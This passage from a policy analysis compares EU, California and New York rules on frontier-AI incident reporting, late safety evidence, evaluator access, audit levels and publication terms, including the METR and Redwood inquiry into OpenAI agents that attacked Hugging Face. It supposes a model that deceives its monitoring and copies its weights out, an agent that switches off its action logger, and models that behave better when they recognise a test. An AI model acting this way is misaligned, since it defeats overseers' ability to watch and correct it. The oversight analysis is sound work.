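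New York's sponsors present the shorter deadline as one of the law's main advantages over California's. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists 72 hours, "as opposed to 15 days", among the law's additional protections. When the deadline starts running may matter as much as its length. A developer in California could investigate for six weeks and argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended. In New York, the 72 hours would start once the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred.

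California's longer period is defensible because, in the first three days, a company may still be trying to stop the incident, and its early account of the cause will often be wrong. The Code handles this best by splitting the report. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the known chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response, while the root-cause analysis can come later. The developer notes in the report any required information it does not yet have. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

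The two American laws allow but do not require a developer to amend its first report. California may therefore only ever receive what the first report must include: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved.

The Commission sets a deadline for each demand for documents or access to a model. In doing so, it must consider the interests of everyone concerned and the need to get on with the investigation. The developer must also provide access to a model "without undue delay", so it should not wait until the last day if it could comply sooner.

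### A timeline for an invented model

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code releases a model called Alder in the EU, California and New York on 1 June 2027. The developer sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter. In July, staff discover that Alder deceived the developer's monitoring system during internal work and copied its weights to an outside server, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

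| Date in 2027 | Event | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of May | Outside evaluators get access | The Code recommends at least 20 business days before release, as Kodama and Chen note |
| Tuesday 18 May | Two weeks before release | The developer must have confirmed its framework under the Code |
| Friday 21 May | The last test ends | Nothing |
| Tuesday 1 June | Release | Model Report to the AI Office; transparency report for California and New York |
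| Tuesday 22 June | 15 business days after release | The Model Report, if the developer qualified for the delay |
| Wednesday 30 June | End of the quarter | Internal-use summaries to both states |
| Wednesday 14 July, 10:00 | Staff discover the deception and the copied weights | The incident clocks start |
| Saturday 17 July, 10:00 | 72 hours later | Incident report to New York |
| Monday 19 July | Five days after discovery | Initial report to the AI Office |
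| Thursday 29 July | 15 days after discovery | Incident report to California |
| Monday 16 August | Four weeks after the initial EU report | Intermediate report to the AI Office |
| Monday 30 August | The developer resolves the incident | The 60-day clock starts |
| Thursday 30 September | End of the quarter | Internal-use summaries to both states |
| Friday 29 October | 60 days after resolution | Final report to the AI Office |
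| Wednesday 1 December | Six months after release | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies |

The incident would probably also require an earlier update to the Model Report, since the Code gives serious incidents as an example of events that can undermine the case for accepting a risk. That update has no fixed date, so the AI Office could have a detailed account of what went wrong in July while the official justification for keeping Alder on the market still dated from June.

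In the 11 days between the last test and the release, the developer has all its results, but no general rule obliges it to show them to anyone outside the company. If the results were alarming and the developer released Alder anyway, the regulator might not learn of them until the day customers started using the model, or until three weeks later.

### Late and missing system cards

In 2025, when publication was voluntary, three developers released models without publishing a model card or system card at the same time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in late March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

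These companies broke promises at most. California enacted SB 53 only on 29 September 2025, and Kodama and Chen date the Code's expectations of its signatories to August 2025. A system card can now serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires, so publishing one late can also break the law.

SB 53 would raise different questions for the three companies. Google's "experimental" label would matter only if it reflected how people used the model. The law exempts access that a developer gives to third parties primarily for developing or evaluating the model, which would cover a small group of testers. Applying the exemption to millions of people who use the model for everyday tasks such as writing emails would be hard to justify.

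OpenAI's argument would depend on how much computing power was used to train the model. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes the training of the base model and any later fine-tuning. A developer cannot escape the duty just by saying that a model is not at the frontier. But outsiders would have trouble checking whether a model is below the threshold, because developers often keep their training compute secret.

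Grok 4 is the easiest case to judge, because a large developer that released a covered model today and published its transparency report a month later would miss the deadline. California's Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's General Business Law Section 1427 will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both provisions apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also publish a basic report on time, but neither provision sets a penalty for failing to do so.

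These sums are small for the companies concerned. For any developer above the $500 million annual revenue threshold, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. If a company expected to earn more than that by launching a week earlier, the fine alone would not be enough reason to wait for the report. New York does have a penalty that grows with time, but according to Morrison Foerster, it is only $1,000 a day and applies to a different document, the registration statement that large developers must file with the state.

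Developers choose the launch date, so if a system card is not ready, they can delay the launch by a week instead of publishing the card late or rushing it. They can fairly say that a rushed card is worse than a late one, because the people who write it are often still analysing tests in the final days before launch, and an error in a published safety document can mislead readers for months.

### Four kinds of late material

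The right response to a late result depends on why it is late. Suppose the AI Office receives four new results about Alder on 1 July, a month after release.

One result is from a cyber test that the developer finished on 12 May but withheld because the score looked bad.

Another is from a study of whether Alder helps novices plan laboratory work. The study was not yet finished on 1 June because the participants needed eight weeks.

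Another test covered an April checkpoint that the developer retrained before release. The result is accurate for that checkpoint, but customers never used that version.

The remaining result is newly discovered. In late June, an engineer reread transcripts from May and noticed that Alder had behaved better in runs where it recognised it was being tested. The developer had the transcripts at release but had not understood them.

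If the AI Office refused to consider late results, the developer that hid the cyber test would get what it wanted. The AI Office would also lose the engineer's discovery, which may be the most important of the four results. Ignoring the April checkpoint result would do little harm, though it might show whether retraining made the model safer.

Fining every late result would work well for the hidden cyber test but badly for the laboratory study and the transcripts. The developer could avoid those fines by never starting studies that last longer than a few weeks, though these are often the most informative, and by never rereading transcripts. Accepting every late result without a penalty would protect honest developers, but it would make the release deadline optional for the others.

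Each kind of late result needs its own rule. A regulator should read a withheld result and fine the developer for withholding it. If a study is unfinished at release, the developer should disclose then that it is running, what it could show and when it will end. If a result comes from an older checkpoint, the developer should name that checkpoint and explain what changed afterwards. For a new discovery, the deadline should be counted from the day the developer makes it.

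The Code comes fairly close to this. Its interim report gives developers some time to finish, but 15 business days would not be enough for the laboratory study. Developers must also update the Model Report after they learn something that materially undermines it, which covers the engineer's discovery. SB 53 is much weaker on both points, because its main deadline is the day of release and it does not require an update when a study ends or a developer finds something new.

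The hardest part is telling the kinds of late result apart. A developer that hid the cyber test has a reason to claim that it found the result in an old folder last week. The Code helps the AI Office somewhat by requiring signatories to document their evaluations and results, keep that documentation for at least ten years after release, and track key decisions in their risk assessment. The AI Office could ask when the test ended, who saw the score and whether anyone discussed leaving it out. A message about the score dated 13 May would settle the matter. If the team discussed the score only in person, the AI Office may have to decide whether to believe the developer.

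### Lateness in EU fine proceedings

The EU has detailed rules for late evidence that a developer sends in its own defence. Before fining a developer, the European Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it respond. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out this procedure. Its stated aim is to reconcile efficient proceedings with the right to be heard.

Under Article 7(2), the Commission sets a time limit of at least 21 days for the developer's written observations and supporting evidence. The Commission "shall not be obliged to take account" of information it receives after the deadline. It may still consider late material, but the regulation does not list criteria for when it should.

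If the Commission notifies a developer of its findings on Monday 1 March 2027 and allows the minimum 21 days, the period starts under Article 12 on the next working day, Tuesday 2 March. Weekends count, because the EU's general rules on time limits treat a period in days as calendar days unless the text provides otherwise. The period therefore ends at midnight at the end of Monday 22 March.

The developer should not wait until then if it can file on Thursday 18 March. Under Article 14(3), a digital document counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement of receipt. If the developer uploads its observations at 22:30 on 22 March and the Commission acknowledges them the next morning, the official date of receipt is 23 March. The developer would have met the requirement in Article 7(2) to send its observations within the time limit, but the same provision allows the Commission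 to disregard information it receives afterwards. A court might well side with the developer, particularly since the Commission must acknowledge observations without delay, but the developer should not rely on that.

A file also does not count as received if the Commission cannot open it, cannot verify its electronic signature, or finds that it contains "viruses, malware or other threats". The last condition could cause trouble in cases about cyber capabilities, where the best evidence may be a transcript in which the model wrote working attack code. A security scanner would rightly flag such a transcript. The Commission must tell the sender promptly and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem, so a developer should not lose its evidence this way. Agreeing on a safe format in advance would still be wise.

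Under Article 13, the developer can ask for more time if it does so before the deadline expires and gives reasons. The Commission then considers whether the request is well supported and whether an extension would harm the investigation. In the example, the developer might write on 15 March that it needs to repeat a disputed test, that the runs take 12 days, and that it wants until 12 April. That request has a reasonable chance, but a request for "more time to prepare" would probably fail because it lacks detail. If the developer first asks on 23 March, it is too late for an extension, even with an excellent reason.

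Article 13 therefore works for unfinished tests but not for new discoveries. A developer running a long test knows by 15 March that its results will be late, but one that discovers a grading error on 31 March could not have known to ask in time. It can still send the correction, though the Commission may not read it.

### Strict exclusion or an open door

The first argument for strictly excluding late results is that accepting them gives developers a reason to delay. If the Commission reads everything whenever it arrives, a developer can hold back its best evidence until there is little time to check it, or send a new batch every month to keep the case from ending. This is unusually easy in AI because developers can train a new checkpoint every few weeks, so they can always point to a newer version with better scores and argue that the findings describe an old model. Strict deadlines are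 also fairer to developers that assign enough staff to finish on time.

The case for always reading late safety evidence is that a model is equally dangerous whether the report on it arrives on time or a day late. A regulator that ignores a late result might leave a dangerous model on the market or restrict a safe one. Reading a ten-page report takes a few hours, while a wrong decision could affect everyone who uses the model. The Commission is also unlikely to run out of time. It has five years after the conduct in question to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

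Much of this disagreement goes away if the regulator separates the decision about the fine from the decision about the model. A fine concerns what the developer did. If a company had a fair chance to defend itself and sent its evidence two months late, excluding that evidence from the decision on the fine is harsh but reasonable. When deciding whether the model is safe to use now, the regulator should want all the information it can get, even from a developer that behaved badly.

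Under the EU's rules, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens fine proceedings. It can also reopen a closed case if the decision to close it relied on incomplete information or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. Late evidence of danger can therefore reopen a case, but the Commission can ignore late evidence that helps the developer. This difference is defensible because the developer usually controls when it submits its own evidence. It is less fair when the developer could not have known about the evidence earlier, and the Commission should then be more willing to consider it.

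Late evidence is often hard to sort into what helps the developer and what hurts it. Suppose a developer facing a fine for weak safeguards sends late test results showing that its new filter blocks 97% of attacks. The results suggest that the model is safer now, but they may also show that the old filter blocked only 60%, which supports the fine. If the Commission reads them to judge the current risk, its staff cannot forget them when they decide on the fine. The most workable approach is probably to read all the results, let the developer comment on the damaging part, and give the helpful part little weight when deciding on the fine.

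Developers may also hesitate to volunteer bad news if it can lead to a fine. The penalty for a late result should therefore depend heavily on what the developer did after discovering the problem. A company that finds an old error and reports it within days should pay little or nothing, while one that withholds it until a journalist asks should pay close to the maximum. SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, which would let a court make that distinction. But the maximum is $1 million, which may be too low to change a large company's behavior.

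## What outside evaluators and auditors must be shown

The European Commission can demand a developer's documents and fine it for an incomplete answer. Third-party evaluators usually have no such power and see only what the developer agrees to show them, so the terms of that agreement largely determine what they can conclude.

### Running a model and knowing about it

Evaluators need to run a model, but they also need facts that running it will not reliably reveal. Suppose a model solves 16 of an evaluator's 200 hacking tasks (8%), and the evaluator concludes that it is a weak hacker. Training information might show that the developer filtered hacking material out of the training data, so a customer could restore the missing skill by fine-tuning the model (training it further on other data). Internal test results might include a run with better tools in which the model solved 45%. Transcripts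 might show that the model refused to attempt half the tasks. A record of known failures might describe a jailbreak that stops the refusals.

The 8% would still be accurate, but the evaluator would have to withdraw its conclusion. Missing facts can also make a model look more capable than it is. For example, 8% could be an overestimate if the training data included answers to some of the tasks.

Charnock and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, showed little deception in tests, and that Apollo Research raised the concern that the model may have recognised it was being tested. Full transcripts and reports of the developer's own tests can help an evaluator judge whether the model is rarely deceptive or behaved differently because it recognised the test.

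A developer that won't share its internal results can at least say whether those results are consistent with the evaluator's. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement exposes no secrets, but an evaluator cannot check it without seeing the results.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms they worked under.

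On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the other six resembled ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July.

All other questions were out of scope, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. In their report, the investigators could therefore explain an incident in July, but not say whether something similar was likely to happen again.

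The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, however, the investigators could not run the main model behind the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing their explanations by running the model again. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They did speak with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

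The initial plan was for a single visit of two days. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total.

| Visit | Records the investigators had | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts at first, then about 200 more; the full set of the agents' messages arrived late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts | A much better account of events, but they warned that they could be missing important ones |
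| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | An account based on slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board |

The warning after the second visit shows why evaluators need to know how a developer chose the records it gave them. OpenAI had picked the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages, identified 15 about the attack, and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They found three, and OpenAI found six after a closer search. OpenAI then repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

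An investigator who sees only 30% of the activity can confirm that something happened but can rarely rule it out. Suppose one of the 1,300 transcripts contained a serious event that none of the others mentioned. If OpenAI had picked 285 transcripts at random, there would have been a 78% chance of leaving that one out, and an investigator who read all 285 could have honestly reported no such event. OpenAI searched for signs of intrusion, so it was probably even more likely to leave out events that didn't look like part of one.

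OpenAI could have provided the fuller transcripts earlier. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but said they were happy to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without it, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the data. It collected the fuller set after its own check confirmed how much was missing.

Six days was also too short for three people to read the material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents made mistakes, which the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. OpenAI helped by raising their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR took no payment but accepted free use of the models, which it estimated was worth about $400,000.

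The investigators described OpenAI as very forthcoming and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed to the short visits and the heavy use of AI agents and concluded, "It's not exactly a complete study." A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and suggested that the law should require access after sufficiently severe incidents.

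OpenAI twice broadened the investigators' access when they pointed out gaps, which made the report much more reliable. But no rule obliged OpenAI to invite them back, and a company with more to hide could have ended access after the first two days. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report.

### Access levels and the EU Code

The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to give that term practical meaning, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before. They match the levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

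| Level | What the evaluator can run or inspect | What the developer tells it | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Several checkpoints; versions without training to refuse; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | The system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and tools; topics in the training data; the safeguards and how well they perform; brief statements about internal results, including conflicting ones | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
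| AL2, "the state of the art" | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; the probabilities behind each output; the filters' responses | Settings used when the model runs; a detailed account of internal test methods | A more reliable estimate of the model's abilities and of how its safeguards hold up under attack |
| AL3, "more innovative" | The model's internal calculations; full access to the filters | The contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds | Probably the most accurate estimate, including of hidden abilities |

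Under AL1, the evaluator can only give the model inputs and study its outputs. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator that asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Under AL2, the evaluator can read the probability the model assigns to that answer. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which may bring out abilities that prompts don't. Under AL3, the evaluator can examine the model's internal calculations for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

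Deeper access carries risks for developers. Output probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and a leaked list of filter weaknesses would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, having evaluators work on site, and giving them accounts that expire. They conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach". OpenAI and Anthropic have already provided parts of it by giving the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with documented vulnerabilities.

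The match between these levels and the Code is open to dispute. The Code gives evaluators who monitor a model after its release access to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should also get these versions before release, since the security risks are similar. This inference is reasonable, but a developer could reply that if the drafters had wanted the same requirement for testing before release, they would have written it into those rules. Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code leaves room for disagreement.

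The time evaluators get is easier to check. All three levels assume at least the Code's 20 business days, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The drawback of a longer period is that the developer may keep changing the model and release something quite different from what the evaluators tested. But extra information can't make up for a very short test, because evaluators would have no time to use it.

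### What an audit can conclude

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence the conclusions of a company-wide audit deserve.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main evidence | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of several versions of one system, plus the company's own statements | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
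| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal records, staff interviews and repeats of some internal tests | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and relevant internal messages | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
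| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for selective reporting. In the hacking example, an AAL-1 auditor would largely have to take the developer's word that no other run gave a worrying result. An AAL-2 auditor could read samples of the test logs and interview the staff who ran the tests, so it would have a fair chance of finding the run in which the model solved 45% of the tasks. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

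A conclusion about one product can also mislead readers about the company. An auditor might correctly find that a developer's public chatbot is well controlled, while staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. The auditor can't ask to test the internal model without knowing it exists, so the higher levels include records of how the company uses its computing power.

Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors do in other fields. This would give developers a reason to share awkward documents. It would work best if the auditor didn't rely on the company for its next contract, and at AAL-3 Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

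The METR and Redwood investigation doesn't match a single level on this scale. It lasted six days, which is shorter than any AAL-1 audit, but the investigators had unredacted transcripts and interviews with researchers, which is closer to AAL-2. A reader would learn more from a list of what the investigators saw than from a single grade.

### The developers' case for limited access

Developers have good reasons to give evaluators different things. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members work with outsiders and notes that no prescribed standards exist.

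Members use outside assessments for three purposes, and the access they give evaluators depends on the purpose. An evaluator that confirms the developer's own results may need the model, the original prompts and the scoring rules. An evaluator that applies its own methods needs more time with the model, but perhaps only the existing documentation. Specialists, such as biologists, may join the developer's team to design a test the developer can't design itself.

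In each case, the Forum recommends giving "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. It argues that few organisations can assess systems rigorously and securely, and that a company's own teams know its systems best. It also points out that evaluators differ in quality, so a developer can't safely give the same material to everyone who asks.

The weakness of the minimum-information rule is that the developer, which knows what the files contain, usually decides what is necessary before the evaluator starts work. At OpenAI, the first 80 transcripts may well have seemed enough to answer seven questions. The investigators discovered that they needed more by analysing those transcripts, asking how OpenAI had chosen them and requesting others. A developer could keep the rule but let evaluators request more information during the work, with someone independent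 to settle disagreements.

The Forum acknowledges that documents describe how a safeguard should work but show little about how it performs under stress. This supports giving evaluators some hands-on access even when their task is only to confirm the developer's reasoning.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also learn from conversations with a company's staff. Those conversations became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October.

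Two of the three linked their dismissal to outside evaluators. Korbak was the technical point of contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, quotes him as writing that OpenAI told him it was firing him over "the way I communicated with METR", but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for raising safety concerns. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

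Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three fired researchers had broken its policies more than once and had mishandled information in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described. It also said it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment. Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

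The dispute could affect evaluators whether or not OpenAI's account is accurate. If it is, OpenAI had to enforce its rules, and a company that can't protect its secrets will probably show outsiders less. But employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may avoid evaluators altogether. The three said their dismissals were already having a chilling effect. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would help both sides.

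### Embedded evaluators

Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, though on narrower terms than METR wanted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. These assessments are the first result of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

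The four firms have different tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. For this work it will get selected models, including some unreleased ones, training data, and records of flagged behaviour. METR will study alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

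OpenAI says that assessors can get checkpoints, source code and training data, and can talk with its engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. That is much more than an evaluator gets when it tests a finished model through an API for a week. Access during training is especially useful because the developer can still change the model if the evaluator finds a problem.

The evaluators still have less access than employees do. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo can speak with during the four-month assessment. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. METR had written in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what employees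 have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. In her view, employees help evaluators find their blind spots. This is a strong objection because an evaluator can't request a document or an interview about a problem it has never heard of. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

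OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak with other employees, and OpenAI has a process for giving them formal statements about what they have learned informally. Restricting Slack access is also easier to defend than restricting interviews, since messages may include personal matters and unrelated commercial secrets. A reasonable compromise would let assessors search channels on safety and testing, and let any employee approach the assessors in confidence.

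### Access that the law requires

The European Commission can legally demand much more access than OpenAI promised its assessors. Article 2 of Regulation 2026/1755 lets it demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The access may include everything the developer's own employees can use, and more. It must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a narrow question about a chatbot's refusals would probably not justify a demand for the weights.

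The developer must not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the work. The Commission can set minimum speeds in advance. This would have helped the investigators at OpenAI, who started with a tenth of the capacity they eventually got.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs of what the Commission's evaluators do, so that the developer can't see the test questions or infer from them what the Commission suspects. But logs also help a company detect intruders, and an evaluator's account with access to model weights would attract thieves. Article 2 therefore allows the Commission to disable logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

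The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. Under Article 3, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Such a link counts against an expert but does not automatically exclude them. A ban would be hard to apply, because organisations with experience of testing frontier models usually got it by working with the companies that make them. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end an appointment if serious doubts arise about the expert's independence or if security lapses.

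These powers belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints. They give no rights to an evaluator that a developer hires or invites, so METR could not have used Article 2 to get the missing transcripts from OpenAI.

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. Their value will depend heavily on their depth, since AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can support very different conclusions. California's standards for verification organisations (SB 813) and its registry of evaluators (AB 1405) can help people judge who is competent, but registration does not by itself give an evaluator access to a company's files. The report of the state's expert group on embedded evaluators was due in November 2026. Australia's proposal is still a bill and has no legal force.

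The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that six companies signed at the White House, mentions independent evaluation but does not set its terms, such as what evaluators may see, how long they have or whom they may interview. OpenAI says that its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much more demanding pledge.

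## Who controls what an evaluator reports

Publication terms determine what an evaluator may tell others about what it saw. A developer with enough control over the report can undo the benefit of access terms that let the evaluator see a lot. In autumn 2026, evaluators disputed publication terms with two companies that had just promised them independence.

### Four powers over a report

A contract can let the developer correct facts in, comment on, redact or approve the evaluator's report. If the developer can correct facts, it can require the evaluator to fix any statement the developer proves false. If it can comment, it can suggest any changes, but the evaluator decides which to make. If it can redact, it can remove material before the evaluator publishes the rest. If it can approve, the evaluator can't publish anything until the developer consents.

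Suppose an evaluator runs a coding agent 200 times and finds that in 12 runs (6%) the agent switched off the program that logged its actions. The evaluator's draft report includes that figure, the command the agent used, and the conclusion that the developer's monitoring is inadequate. The table shows what could happen to this finding.

| Power | What the developer does | What the reader learns |
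|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | Shows from server records that the logger crashed by itself in 3 of the 12 runs | The agent switched off the logger in 9 of 200 runs (4.5%), and the monitoring is inadequate |
| Comment | Argues that staff would notice a missing log within an hour, and asks for milder wording | The agent switched off the logger in some runs, and the monitoring "could be strengthened" |
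| Redact | Removes the command and the percentage as confidential | The agent sometimes switched off the logger, and the monitoring is inadequate |
| Approve | Refuses consent, or never replies | Nothing |

Letting a developer correct factual errors makes an evaluator's report better. But the developer could also use this right to dispute the evaluator's judgments, for example by calling the word "inadequate" a factual error. A contract should therefore limit corrections to statements that can be checked against records, such as counts, dates and model versions.

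A developer's comments on a draft report are the hardest influence for outsiders to detect. If the evaluator changes its wording in response, it can still truthfully claim that it controlled its conclusions. The developer may be right to object. For example, it might argue that a safety gap its staff would notice within an hour is less serious than one they would never notice. But readers of the final report see neither that argument nor the original wording.

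Redacting the command that triggers a weakness protects customers until the developer fixes it, but readers need the percentage of runs that fail to tell a rare fault from one that occurs in half of all runs.

A developer with the power to approve effectively has the other three powers too, because it can demand any edit or cut as a condition of approval. It will therefore seldom need to refuse. An evaluator that expects the developer to contest a sentence may also drop it before the developer reads the draft.

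### What OpenAI's contracts allowed in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside evaluators. One excerpt lets the evaluator use its work for research and publication if the use is not commercial, it discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and the evaluator submits the text "for review and approval in writing". These terms gave OpenAI the strongest of the four powers.

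It said it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It also named reports that evaluators had published after this review, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. It said that it never makes payment depend on an assessment's results.

The same excerpt defines confidential information broadly. It covers the outputs of "Non-Public Models" and any work the evaluator created using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released that version by the time the evaluator wants to publish. If OpenAI shelved a model because an evaluator found it dangerous, the finding would stay confidential. The definition would also cover versions trained not to refuse requests, which developers rarely release, so OpenAI could keep those results confidential even after launching the ordinary version.

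Another excerpted clause also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI had approved its report.

A third, milder excerpt lets researchers publish noncommercial results from the public version of a model without approval. The duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, but most readers will have stopped using the model by then. Researchers may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

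OpenAI calls these excerpts illustrative, so other contracts may differ. It deserves credit for publishing them, because the public would otherwise know much less about the terms that governed reports that looked independent.

### The promises of September and the talks of October

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that risk prevention needed time to catch up. His plan included embedded evaluators, who would report incidents and check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

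Amodei also said that month that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". In OpenAI's fuller version, developers and assessors would agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their findings, and developers could protect sensitive information. Both promises are hard to reconcile with letting developers approve reports. OpenAI's version would clearly allow redaction, and Amodei's covers only "key findings", which may be less than a full report.

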